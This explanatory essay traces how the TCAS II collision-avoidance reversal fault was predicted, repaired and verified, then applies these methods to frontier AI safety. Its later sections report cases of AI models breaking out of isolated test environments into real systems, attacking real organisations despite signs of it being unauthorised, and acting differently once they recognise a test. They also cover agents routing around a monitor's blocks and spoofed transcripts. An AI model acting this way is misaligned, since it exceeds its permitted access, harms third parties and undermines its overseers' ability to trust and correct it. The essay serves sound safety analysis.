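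In early 2000 a project run by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, simulated encounters that could plausibly happen in service. Two aircraft approach each other at the same altitude, and a controller notices late and tells one crew to descend. At about the same moment, TCAS tells that crew to climb and the other to descend. If the first crew obeys the controller and the second obeys TCAS, both aircraft descend. The new reversals in Version 7.0 were meant for cases like this, but in the simulations they came too late or not at all.

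Chabert (2004), in *SIR Final Report*, traces the failure to three rules:

- **The 100-foot rule.** Two aircraft that descend side by side may never be 100 feet apart, so the condition in the table never becomes true.
- **The priority rule.** Only the aircraft with the lower transponder address can start a reversal. If the other one calculates that a reversal is necessary, nothing happens.
- **The compliance rule.** When a unit predicts whether its current advisory will work, it assumes that its own crew is following it. An aircraft that is descending against a "climb" advisory can therefore appear in its own calculation as about to climb out of danger.

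In March 1995, Thierry Arino and Francis Casaux described a related case, a theoretical collision under TCAS version 6.04a in which only one aircraft had working TCAS. Version 7.0 partly fixed that case but still did not allow a reversal when the aircraft were within 100 feet of each other. Chabert believes this restriction was an oversight in the earlier change and sees no operational reason for it. The engineers had derived a requirement from a known failure, but the requirement covered only part of that failure.

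By October 2000 the EUROCONTROL team had drafted a correction, CP112. On 31 January 2001 a controller near Yaizu in Japan confused two Japan Airlines flights and told the wrong one, a Boeing 747, to descend. Its TCAS then advised the crew to climb, but they kept descending. The other aircraft, a DC-10, was also descending, as its own TCAS advised. The two narrowly missed each other after a violent manoeuvre that injured about 100 people.

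On 1 July 2002 a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, and all 71 people on board the two aircraft died. Chabert gives the sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend. |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS issues "climb" to the Tupolev and "descend" to the Boeing. Both crews descend. |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev. |
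| 21:35:10 | TCAS instructs the Boeing's crew to descend faster. |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev's crew to climb faster. |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide. |

For 36 seconds the Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller. Neither aircraft received a reversal. Chabert concludes that TCAS worked as specified, but that the reversal logic did not achieve its intended purpose. As with the braking logic at Warsaw, a proof that the program met its specification would not have prevented the accident.

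Besides these worst cases, *Decision criteria for regulatory measures on TCAS II version 7.1* (Chabert and Drévillon, 2008) reports eight other occurrences in Europe over five years in which only chance prevented a collision. Analysts found these events because they were searching for them. Zeitlin and colleagues report that every monitoring programme that looked for the fault found examples.

The 2000 prediction doesn't fully fit either method. The analysts had no accident with version 7.0 to learn from, and they didn't formally prove anything. They knew how controllers and pilots behave, had a theoretical precursor from 1995, and simulated the logic until it failed. They had a draft correction three months before Yaizu and 20 months before Überlingen.

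### How large the danger was

The estimate of collision risk starts from very few events. One major European airline had two occurrences between April 2001 and May 2002, while it flew 30,190 hours a month. Two events in 14 × 30,190 = 422,660 hours is about 4.7 per million flight hours. From how closely aircraft had passed in known cases, analysts put the chance that an occurrence would end in a collision at 4.6 in a thousand:

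4.7 × 10⁻⁶ × 4.6 × 10⁻³ ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁸

This is 2.2 collisions per 100 million flight hours. European aircraft flew about 12.5 million hours a year, so the fault could be expected to cause about one collision every four years.

Chabert and Drévillon put the figure at 2.7 per 100 million flight hours in their summary, more than 25 times the tolerable rate of one per billion flight hours for catastrophic events caused by equipment. The figure also covers another fault in version 7.0. About two-thirds of advisories in Europe were to limit a climb or descent, and TCAS announced these as "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". Some crews changed their vertical speed in the wrong direction. In 2003 the crew of an Airbus A320 over France received an advisory to reduce their rate of climb, but increased it from about 3,300 to more than 6,000 feet a minute.

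Version 7.0 had introduced this wording because some pilots had taken the previous message, "Reduce climb, reduce climb", to mean "climb". The new wording caused another misunderstanding. Replaying the old incidents would probably not have revealed it, since the simulated pilot would have to be capable of misunderstanding the new phrase too.

The estimated collision rate from the reversal fault alone was about 22 times the tolerable rate. This estimate is based on only two events, so the uncertainty is large. Zeitlin and colleagues give a 95% range of 0.57 to 17 occurrences of the fault per million hours. If the estimated chance of a collision in each occurrence is right, this corresponds to 0.26 to 7.8 collisions per 100 million hours. Even the lowest figure is about two and a half times the tolerable rate.

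EUROCONTROL's later study, *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010), added British and French recordings from 2009, which covered 3.4 million flight hours and contained two new events of each kind. The estimated combined risk fell to 0.98 per 100 million hours, still about ten times the tolerable rate.

### The repair, step by step

CP112 would have helped in only about half the cases. It detected when a crew was manoeuvring against its advisory, but because of the priority rule this could trigger a reversal only if that crew's aircraft had the lower transponder address. Changing the rule itself might have caused trouble with the thousands of units already in service. The team instead looked for a sign of danger that both aircraft could detect. In the real events they examined, both units were predicting a very small vertical gap at closest approach. The improved version, CP112E,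 uses that prediction in six steps:

1. It waits at least 10 seconds after the first advisory, so that the crew has time to follow it. It allows no reversal in the last 4 seconds, when it would be useless.
2. It predicts the vertical gap at closest approach, using the most pessimistic vertical speed for the other aircraft that the tracking allows. The test is positive if the gap is less than 120 feet, the aircraft are now less than 600 feet apart vertically, and both are climbing or both are descending at more than 1,000 feet a minute.
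3. It repeats the test and continues only if at least two of the last three results were positive, because a single one may be a tracking error.
4. It compares the current advisory with its opposite. It reverses if the current one will give less than the target separation and the opposite one will put the aircraft on the correct side of the other.
5. If these steps don't lead to a reversal and both aircraft have TCAS, it checks its own crew's response. After a "climb" advisory, for example, a descent of more than 1,200 feet a minute counts as going the wrong way. The prediction then uses the aircraft's actual vertical speed, and the advisory reverses if the predicted gap is less than 120 feet.
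6. If the advisories require the aircraft to cross altitudes, it blocks a reversal that would come before the crew has had time to follow the first advisory and too late to work.

Using the predicted gap works around the priority rule. If the crew of the aircraft with the lower address is obeying, its unit only needs to predict that the two aircraft will end up too close, without establishing that the other crew is disobeying. CP112E also relaxes the 100-foot rule, so a reversal can happen when the aircraft are at the same altitude.

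The last step deals with a different weakness. Version 7.0 could bring two aircraft close together even when both crews obeyed every advisory. In one simulated encounter, an aircraft climbing very fast towards another received an advisory to keep climbing just as its crew was levelling off. Six seconds later, when the crew had just started to climb again, the system reversed the advisory. The aircraft passed less than 100 feet apart, but would have passed more than 400 feet apart without the reversal.

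At Überlingen, the 10-second wait would have ended at 21:35:06, 26 seconds before the collision. Chabert simulated that accident and three other real events with CP112E, and in all four the reversal came more than 10 seconds before closest approach. In the Belgian event of July 2001, version 7.0 had reversed one second before closest approach, and the aircraft passed 108 feet apart vertically. With CP112E, the simulated vertical gap was 635 feet, or 520 feet with the transponder addresses exchanged.

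### Testing on simulated encounters

The team had studied these four events while designing the change, so the events were a weak test of it. The team then tested the change more broadly with encounter models, which randomly generate large numbers of close encounters. Analysts use radar recordings to calculate how often aircraft approach at each angle, speed and climb rate, then draw new encounters from those frequencies. The European model used about a year of French and British radar data. An older model from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) doesn't represent any real airspace, but it is a harsher test because it contains more encounters that require a reversal.

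Each encounter runs once with TCAS and once without. The result is a risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of a near mid-air collision with TCAS / probability without it

A near mid-air collision here means two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Analysts usually assume that one in ten would be an actual collision. *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) later used 500,000 encounters built from nine months of US radar data to test version 7.1, which combines CP112E with a clearer "Level off, level off" message. The table below gives results for encounters in which both aircraft have TCAS and one crew ignores it.

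| Encounter model and study | Version 7.0 | With the change | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO, Chabert | 11.0% | 7.0% | 36% |
| ICAO, MIT Lincoln Laboratory | 42.2% | 32.0% | 24% |
| European, Chabert | 19.0% | 16.8% | 12% |
| European, MIT Lincoln Laboratory | 23.1% | 20.2% | 13% |
| Older US, MITRE | 9.7% | 8.1% | 16% |
| US radar data from 2007–08, Espindle and colleagues | 9.85% | 9.61% | 2% |

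All six comparisons favour the change, but their other results differ widely. Two teams using the ICAO model got 11% and 42% for the same version of TCAS, so the absolute figures must depend heavily on how each team set up its simulation. The benefit is tiny in the newest US model. One likely reason is that more aircraft in that model fly level, which makes the encounters easier for TCAS. When version 7.1 changed the vertical gap in that study, the gap widened in 91% of cases and narrowed in 9%.

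CP112E did worse in one scenario, in which Chabert paired a crew that ignores TCAS with an "aggressive" crew. The aggressive crew responds to "climb" by climbing at 3,700 feet a minute but reacts to a reversal with less acceleration than the logic is designed for. In the European model, the risk ratio rose from 9.9% to 10.6% when the aircraft reported altitude in steps of 100 feet, and from 8.8% to 9.0% with steps of 25 feet.

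The time needed to reverse a climb helps to explain the result. At 3,700 feet a minute, an aircraft climbs about 62 feet a second. Decelerating at a quarter of gravity, or 8 feet per second squared, it needs almost 8 seconds to stop climbing, after the 2.5 seconds the crew takes to react. It is therefore still going the wrong way for the first ten seconds after the reversal. The increase came from only five encounters with the coarser altitude reports and two with the finer ones, and Chabert doubts whether such a pilot is realistic. Even so, the increase is hard to reconcile with the report's general statement that the change is robust to unusual pilots.

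Zeitlin and colleagues compared the risk of installing CP112E with the risk of leaving version 7.0 in place. If every crew followed every advisory, installing CP112E would be slightly riskier, though both risks would be minute. The risks are equal when crews follow about 99% of advisories. When crews follow fewer than that, leaving version 7.0 in place becomes about seven times as risky as installing CP112E. Real crews follow far less than 99% of advisories. Chabert and Drévillon use a model based on airline recordings in which a fifth of pilots do not respond at all.

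The FAA's technical centre also ran five million stress cases designed to push TCAS beyond normal conditions, and several thousand gave different results with the new logic. Analysts examined the near collisions among these and found no type of encounter that exposed a weakness in the reversals. Specialists also read the draft pseudocode by hand and found a few significant logical errors. They confirmed that the change affected only the intended part of the program, and summarized the old and new logic in decision tables, a format close to RSML's.

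Aircraft already in service still had the fault after the design was corrected. The European Union required the corrected version, 7.1, on new aircraft from March 2012 and on existing ones from December 2015. European analysts had predicted the fault more than 15 years before the 2015 deadline.

### The property that would have exposed it

Suppose a team had built a formal model of version 7.0 in the late 1990s. To find the fault, they would have needed a property such as this:

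*If two TCAS aircraft have been descending together for 10 seconds since their first advisories, their predicted vertical gap is less than 100 feet, and at least 10 seconds remain before closest approach, a reversal follows within 3 seconds.*

A second version would cover two climbing aircraft. A model checker would soon have found a counterexample that is essentially the Überlingen collision. Two aircraft start at the same altitude, one crew descends against its "climb" advisory while the other obeys "descend", and the gap between them never reaches 100 feet.

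However, the team would have found the fault only by letting the simulated crews disobey their advisories. If both crews always obey, one climbs while the other descends, so they never descend together for 10 seconds. The first half of the property is then never true, so the proof would succeed despite the fault, without testing the reversal logic.

Engineers could have written the property without an accident to learn from. According to Chabert, they added the new reversals particularly for pilots who do not follow their advisories. To express that purpose as a formula, they would have had to specify when a reversal must come. The exact numbers above are easier to choose with hindsight, and CP112E itself breaks the property in places because it deliberately avoids reversing just after an instruction to climb or descend faster. The engineers would have had to add such exceptions to the property,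 as Miller and colleagues did for their flight guidance system.

The weakness that affected crews who obeyed their advisories requires a different property. If both crews follow every advisory, a reversal must not turn a safe gap into a near collision. Checking this property can reveal a fault even under the original assumptions about pilots.

### ACAS X

The FAA has sponsored a successor to TCAS II called ACAS X. TCAS II follows rules that engineers wrote and adjusted by hand. For ACAS X, designers instead built a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and assigned penalties to collisions and unnecessary alerts. A computer then calculated the advisory with the lowest expected total penalty for each situation and stored the results in a large table. An engineer can't check this table for a mistaken 100-foot rule, because it contains no such rules.

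Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, Khalil Ghorbal and colleagues examined a development version in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). They identified the positions in which an advisory is safe and proved the result with a theorem prover that can handle continuous motion. They then compared the table with those safe regions, rather than trying to prove the whole table correct.

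In a simplified case, another aircraft approaches in level flight at the same altitude, and the crew is advised to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. To be safe, their aircraft must be 100 feet higher when the two meet. The crew takes 5 seconds to react. Accelerating upward at 8 feet per second squared, the aircraft reaches the advised climb rate in about 3.1 seconds and climbs 39 feet in that time. It needs another (100 − 39) / 25 ≈ 2.4 seconds to climb the remaining distance. The advisory is therefore safe if it comes at least about 10.5 seconds before the aircraft meet, and unsafe if it comes later. Jeannin and colleagues proved general conditions of this kind for many combinations of altitude, speed and advisory.

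They found positions where the table's advisory lay outside the safe region. Not all of these counterexamples would end in a collision, since ACAS X can still strengthen or reverse its advice. In later work, the group therefore also identified advisories that are unsafe if left unchanged but that a later advisory can still make safe.

Their model assumes that the crew with the advisory responds as expected, but that the other aircraft continues at a steady vertical speed rather than responding to an advisory of its own. An advisory to descend would therefore fail the test when the other aircraft is at the same altitude and already descending at the same rate, even if the team did not know about the Überlingen collision. The proof does not cover a crew that disobeys its own advisory, an aircraft that suddenly changes its vertical speed, or a sensor that gives the wrong altitude.

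In 2018, RTCA, which writes US aviation equipment standards, and its European counterpart EUROCAE published a standard for the airliner version of ACAS X. The 2015 counterexamples came from an earlier version of the system, so they don't show that equipment built to the standard has the same problems. TCAS II version 7.1 remains in service.

### What each method found

| Method | What it found | When | Cost | What it could not have found |
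|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness and consistency analysis | Missing and conflicting cases in a specification older than version 7.0 | 1996 | A formal specification and some false alarms | A clear, consistent rule that is dangerous |
| Model checking | Conflicting transitions in part of version 6.00 | 1998 | Translation of part of the specification and a simplified model of the other aircraft | Faults in the parts left out or added later |
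| Simulation of plausible encounters | Version 7.0's reversal fault | 2000 | An analysis project, before any accident with the new logic | How often the fault occurs in service |
| Monitoring and accident investigation | Real occurrences of the fault, their approximate rate, and crews who misread an advisory | 2001–2009 | 71 deaths, about 100 injuries and years of recordings | A fault that had not yet shown itself in flight |
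| Encounter models | The benefit of CP112E and a scenario in which it did worse | 2003–2009 | Millions of simulated encounters based on radar data | The effect of behaviour missing from the models |
| Manual code review | Logical errors in the draft of CP112E | By 2006 | Specialists' time | Whether crews would follow the advisories |
| Proof about continuous motion | Unsafe advisories in a development version of ACAS X | 2015 | A mathematical model and a guided proof | Danger from crews or sensors that break the proof's assumptions |

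## Applying the two methods to frontier AI systems

The engineers who repaired TCAS II could analyse written rules and learn from years of flight recordings. Frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, provide much less of both. Their behaviour comes from training on huge amounts of data rather than from written rules, and developers replace them every few months. Researchers disagree about whether the failures of older machines can make up for this lack.

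### The dispute over precedents

Kroll and colleagues think they can. They draw six lessons from earlier disasters and describe how each applies to AI companies.

| Lesson | Disasters they cite | What they see in AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations underestimate risk. | Challenger, Three Mile Island | They treat benchmark scores as proof of safety. |
| Incentives favour growth and schedules. | Boeing 737 MAX | Safety reviewers can't veto a release. |
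| Permanent rush uses up safety margins. | Chernobyl, USS Scorpion | They release test versions that others then depend on. |
| Bad news doesn't reach the top. | Silicon Valley Bank, Facebook | They sideline research on harm. |
| Safe components don't make a safe system. | Chernobyl, cybersecurity incidents | They rely on filters around the model. |
| Designers pass responsibility to operators. | Uber's 2018 crash, Air France 447, Chernobyl | They blame the human "in the loop". |

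One argument for deriving AI safety requirements from past failures has three premises: disasters in many industries had the same organizational causes, AI companies work under the same conditions, and these conditions cause harm whatever the technology. Its proponents conclude that nobody needs to reinvent safety for AI, and they reject questions about the dangers of hypothetical future systems.

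The first premise depends on how the disasters were chosen. The paper calls them "salient examples" and gives no inclusion rule. For each lesson, it uses cases in which researchers had already found that cause, and Chernobyl supports three of the six lessons, so the table contains fewer independent cases than it seems to. The paper also mostly leaves out successes. Silicon Valley Bank's risk staff found in a test that rising interest rates would hurt the bank, then changed the assumptions in their model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later. To know how strong a warning sign this was, one would need to count the banks that did the same and survived.

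The closest they come to a comparison is the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme for submarine hulls. The only submarine they count as lost under the programme, the Scorpion, had returned to sea after the Navy cut safety work from its overhaul. But this is one case, and the Navy's court of inquiry could not establish for certain why the submarine sank.

The second premise has better support. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring 2026 the company was producing new training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, faster than it could check them. The third premise is also plausible, because in any company with managers and deadlines, a warning can fail to reach someone with the authority to act. So the organizational lessons probably transfer. AI could still have new technical hazards, however, and a company whose managers repeat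 Boeing's mistakes could also have a product that fails in a way no aircraft could.

Kroll and colleagues say they disagree with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, among others. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI system might become more capable than the people who oversee it and have different goals. It would then have a reason to behave well while people could still correct it, and to stop them from correcting it later. A good test record would therefore be weak evidence of safety, and the first catastrophe might leave nobody able to learn from it.

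No past failure can confirm a premise about systems that don't exist yet. But Bostrom does point out that an AI system, unlike an O-ring or TCAS, might look for ways around its safeguards or behave differently when tested. This matters for transfer because the system's record under those safeguards may not show how it will behave without them. The claim that there may be no chance to learn is weaker, because smaller failures may come before a catastrophe, as O-ring erosion came before the loss of Challenger. People can learn from these smaller failures if the mechanism is the same.

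### Deriving a requirement from incidents in 2026

Developers use capture-the-flag challenges to test how well a model can attack computers. The model must break into a machine on a closed practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that during such challenges, versions of its model Claude broke into the real systems of three organizations. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests. Neither company knew it was open. In the most serious incident, Claude obtained login details and several hundred rows of real data.

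Anthropic found the incidents by searching 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar event. In six runs, or about one in 23,500, Claude had broken into a real system. Incident catalogs can't provide such a figure. However, it isn't a failure rate for Claude, because it depends on how many of the environments had an open connection. The search missed some runs. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, and then scanned about 481 million records without finding another as serious.

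The engineer next lists the possible causes:

- The test environment had an open connection to the internet.
- The prompts did not state which systems Claude was allowed to attack.
- In at least two of the three incidents, Claude had trouble reaching its intended target and looked for another.
- Nobody monitored the runs as they happened.
- The models misread or disregarded evidence that the systems were real.

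The first cause passes Lewis's test in every case, because Claude couldn't have reached a real system without a connection. Anthropic tested the last cause with an experiment that is impossible after an air crash. It restarted the models partway through the recorded runs and changed the evidence in front of them. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead with the attack much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorized it. Claude Mythos 5's behavior changed little when the signs of a real network were clearer, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A third model had stopped on its own in the original run, which Anthropic at first found encouraging, but it continued in most of the reruns.

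In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September, after further investigation, its explanation also included two faults in the models, which were biased reasoning about whether the environment was real and a willingness to do harm to finish a task. It conceded that it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. An engineer who read only the July report would write requirements for networks but none for training.

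The causes in training are much harder to establish. Anthropic suspected training environments in which a model can score well by cheating. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments with this flaw, and the model then attacked simulated systems. This shows that such training can cause the behaviour, but not that it did here. Anthropic also examined the training of its production models but found no definitive root cause for the biased reasoning.

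The open connection is therefore the best cause to design against. It was necessary in every incident, and the people who run the tests control it. The engineer might write:

*Before each test in which a model may attack computer systems, a person who did not set up the environment shall try to reach real networks from inside it by every route on a written list. The test shall not start unless every attempt fails.*

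To check compliance, she can leave a connection open in a practice environment and see whether the checker finds it. She should also see whether the checker approves a properly sealed environment.

The incidents support requiring a check more strongly than they support having a second person do it. Nobody confirmed the isolation, and the person who set up the environment might have found the fault by looking. A second person helps most if the first misunderstood what the environment was supposed to block, and even then only if somebody has written that down. Anthropic's new rules for its partners require a check before every evaluation but don't specify who should do it.

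### Trying the requirement on other incidents

The requirement would have prevented all three incidents that it came from, which is a weak test. Three others can serve as held-out cases.

The first case is the fourth Claude incident, from January. In the second, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, the company's models broke out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI for six days. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 took part in the attack. In the third case, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5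 internet access for a test, and the model took unauthorized actions online.

| Incident | Isolation at the start | Would the check have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Open by mistake | Yes |
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | Closed, then broken | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 at AISI | Open on purpose | No |

The one success is weak evidence because the January incident involved the same partner and the same kind of mistake as the original three. The requirement fails in both of the independent cases. It is still worth adopting, because it is easy to implement and would probably have prevented four break-ins, but it can't contain a model that finds a new way out.

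Anthropic's new rules go further than this requirement. Before a series of tests, partners should have the model try to escape under close human supervision, ideally inside a second isolated environment. They should also confirm that the challenge can be solved, because agents that can't complete a task often look for another way. During the test, a monitor should end the run if the model leaves its permitted scope. The first of these rules might have exposed the flaw in the Hugging Face case, and the last might have limited the harm in the AISI case. But both cases were known when Anthropic wrote the rules, so only new incidents can test them fairly.

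Anthropic now also wants prompts to state boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". In the terms used for the level crossing, the claim is a domain assumption and the instruction is part of the specification. If the assumption is false, the model may draw false conclusions from it, such as that a company it has found must be imaginary. The instruction applies whether or not the model has internet access.

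Anthropic also built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident to see whether its newer models would behave better. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in about 30%. But the newer models did this only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation, so the result doesn't show how often they would do it on a real network. This is a mild version of Bostrom's problem, that a system may behave differently when it recognizes a test.

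The Hugging Face case also raises doubts about the records. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. Air crash investigators seldom have to ask whether flight recorder data are genuine.

The 2026 incidents support part of each side's argument. Two companies each lacked a crucial fact, which closely fits Kroll and colleagues' account of fragmented knowledge. But none of the disasters in their table involved a machine finding an unknown flaw in its own container. The Claude incidents are poor evidence for Bostrom's fears, since Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task, worked together or tried to evade oversight. People could still correct the models, and people learned quickly, with Anthropic beginning its own search two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

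### Hazards that no incident list contains

STPA starts from who controls what in a system and doesn't need a past incident. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies it to an AI agent that runs experiments inside an AI company and might leak the company's secret code. Mylius started from six losses and 18 hazards, listed unsafe commands, and looked for explanations of four of them.

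In one of Mylius's scenarios, the company decides too late to shut the agent down. Staff notice an attempted leak, but the company wants the research finished and the security team lacks the authority to insist on a shutdown. In another, a software error makes a safety command fail, and nothing in the system confirms whether the command has worked. A list of incidents records what happened, so it might include a leak, but it would not include a missing confirmation that has not yet contributed to an incident.

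The Anthropic incidents also involved missing confirmation. If an engineer had asked when the command to start a test is unsafe, an obvious answer would have been "when the environment has an open connection". She would then have asked how anyone would know, and found that nobody was checking. Mylius published his analysis four months before the earliest of these incidents, but he excluded testing before deployment, so it would not have led anyone directly to require this check. The question is also easier to think of in hindsight.

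His study is good evidence that STPA can produce such scenarios, but not that it finds more of them than other methods do. He compared his results with a published sketch of a safety case that was never meant to be complete, and he accepts that other systematic methods might find the same causes. A stronger test would be to give several teams the design of a test environment from 2025 and count how many identify the open connection.

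STPA seems to require a manageable amount of effort. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects. Fixing those defects early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) offers a list of prompts to help engineers work out how people could lose control of an AI system. It covers only one controller and one controlled process, and leaves out systems with several agents and systems that change their own training. The Hugging Face case involved more than a thousand agents, so it is outside the part of the method that has been worked out. Barrett and colleagues call it "an open question" whether the method can deal with systems as capable as people, or more so, and no evidence on this can yet exist. The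 control diagram assumes that commands go down and information comes back up. If a system can persuade its supervisors or alter its own logs, the diagram no longer shows who controls whom.

### A proof about the whole world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a much more ambitious approach with three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Barrett and colleagues list the paper among the works that call for provably safe AI.

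This has the same structure as the proof for the level crossing. The world model contains the domain assumptions, W. Dalrymple and colleagues' "specification" is closer to the requirement, R, because it concerns effects in the world.

Andrew Dickson objected in the same year that a proof is about symbols and can't guarantee anything about the physical world. He also argued that the most worrying threats involve things too complicated to model or measure well enough, such as the human body. The first objection applies to every proof in engineering, including the useful ones. The second is more damaging because it concerns how inaccurate the assumptions would be. Jeannin and colleagues needed little more than positions, speeds and a reaction time to model two approaching aircraft, but the world model for an AI system that gives medical advice to millions of people would have to include those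 people.

The proposal partly addresses this by allowing weaker guarantees. The verifier can prove a limit on the probability of harm, and the world model can use cautious assumptions where knowledge is poor. At the crossing, an engineer could assume that vehicles need 40 seconds to get clear instead of 12. Drivers would wait longer, but the low-loader would be safe. Caution is more restrictive when the world model includes human behaviour. If the model must allow for any reader doing anything with an answer, a system may be provably safe only if it gives no answers.

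A limit on the probability of harm also doesn't remove the doubt about W. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of a disaster is at most one in a million if the world model is right, and that there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. In the worst case, the omission makes the disaster certain. The overall limit is then

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.01

This is 10,000 times the proved figure. A better proof would hardly change it, but a smaller and better understood world model would.

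### A proof about a network

Isolation is a far easier property to prove. Suppose a test machine has links to three others: its target, a server that stores logs, and the server that runs the model. The requirement is that every machine it can reach, directly or through others, is on a list of these three. A person who checks the test machine's links will find nothing wrong. But if the log server also has a link to the internet, a program that follows every link will find a counterexample in two steps:

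test machine → log server → internet

Fifty machines can have up to 50 × 49 = 2,450 one-way links between them, which is too many to check reliably by hand before every test, but a program can check them all almost instantly.

W assumes that the description the program reads matches the real network. At Anthropic and Irregular, the real network differed from the intended one, so a proof about the intended design would have been valid but useless. The program therefore has to read the actual settings, and someone should still try the connection. W also assumes that the machines pass on only the traffic their settings allow. In the Hugging Face case, an unknown flaw made this kind of assumption false.

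Engineers can rely less on the second assumption by proving properties of the isolating software. In 2009 an Australian group proved that seL4, a small operating-system kernel, meets its specification, assuming the hardware works correctly. Most isolation software is far larger than seL4 and has no such proof.

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, consulted more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society. They ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance and described it as a way to prevent specific dangerous actions, such as copying data out without permission. Detailed permissions for AI agents came third. The ranking reflects opinions about importance and is not evidence that formal verification will succeed. Three of the researchers work for Irregular, and another co-founded a company that could profit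 from the recommendation on formal verification. They disclosed this, and independent reviewers looked for signs of bias.

### Well-formed and wrong

Restrictions on what an agent does can also be exact. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour in language-model agents. They consider specification the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning, although such translations usually follow the language's grammar.

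Take the rule that an agent must log in before it reads any data. A translation might be:

*For every step i at which the agent reads data, there is a step j at which it logs in.*

This is precise, and a program can check it, but an agent that reads the data first and logs in afterwards also satisfies it. The correct version adds the condition j < i. Without it, a verifier would approve the bad plan, and the approval would look the same as a sound one. The high success rates in Beg and colleagues' experiment don't rule out this problem.

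Even a correct rule may not make the whole task safe. Dantas and colleagues use a measure called the safe success rate:

safe success rate = tasks completed both correctly and safely / all tasks

In one study of agents that carry out transactions, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely, because after each block they found another unsafe route. As a rough calculation, if each unsafe attempt independently has a 6% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 12 gets through is 1 − 0.94¹², or about 52%. A monitor that checks one action at a time therefore needs a rule for when to end the task.

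These figures should not carry much weight individually. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main conclusions the lowest certainty rating, and each of those seven rests on one or two studies in narrow settings. They rate only six of the 38 studies as having a low risk of bias. Newer models may also translate better. But as long as a translation can be grammatical and wrong, a person needs to test each formula on a few plans it should reject.

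### Which requirements suit which method

A requirement suits formal specification if engineers can state it in terms of things the machine and its safeguards can detect, such as connections, permissions and the order of events.

| Requirement | What it depends on | Most suitable method |
|---|---|---|
| The test environment has no route to a real network. | Links between machines | Proof, with a check of the real connection |
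| The agent uses only the accounts on a list. | Requests the agent makes | Proof or automatic blocking |
| A person approves a payment before the agent makes it. | Order of events | Proof, once someone has tested the formula |
| Staff stop a dangerous run in time. | Authority, workload and pressure | Past failures and STPA |
| The model does no harm. | Effects on people | Past failures, STPA and testing |
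| The model is honest. | What the model takes to be true | Testing, with no exact statement so far |

Even requirements in the top half of the table depend on precise wording. In one of the Anthropic incidents, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and Claude attacked the real one. A list of permitted network addresses, unlike a name, would have distinguished between the two.

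Harmlessness is hard to define because the same command can be an exercise on a practice machine and an attack on a company's server. A rule about commands alone can't separate the two cases. Engineers can prevent this kind of harm without a general definition of it by isolating the system so that the command can reach only the practice machine. They have no comparable way to isolate advice that a person reads and acts on.

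A specification for honesty would need a variable for what the model takes to be true, much as the A320's logic needed one for whether the aircraft had landed. The A320 had sensors in its landing gear to help determine this, but what a model takes to be true is harder to measure. Mythos 5 stated repeatedly that it was in a simulation. Anthropic questioned the model, reran parts of the incident and examined the model's internal activity to find out whether these statements matched its internal state. The model's answers were inconsistent, and its internal activity gave only weak evidence that some of the statements might not match.
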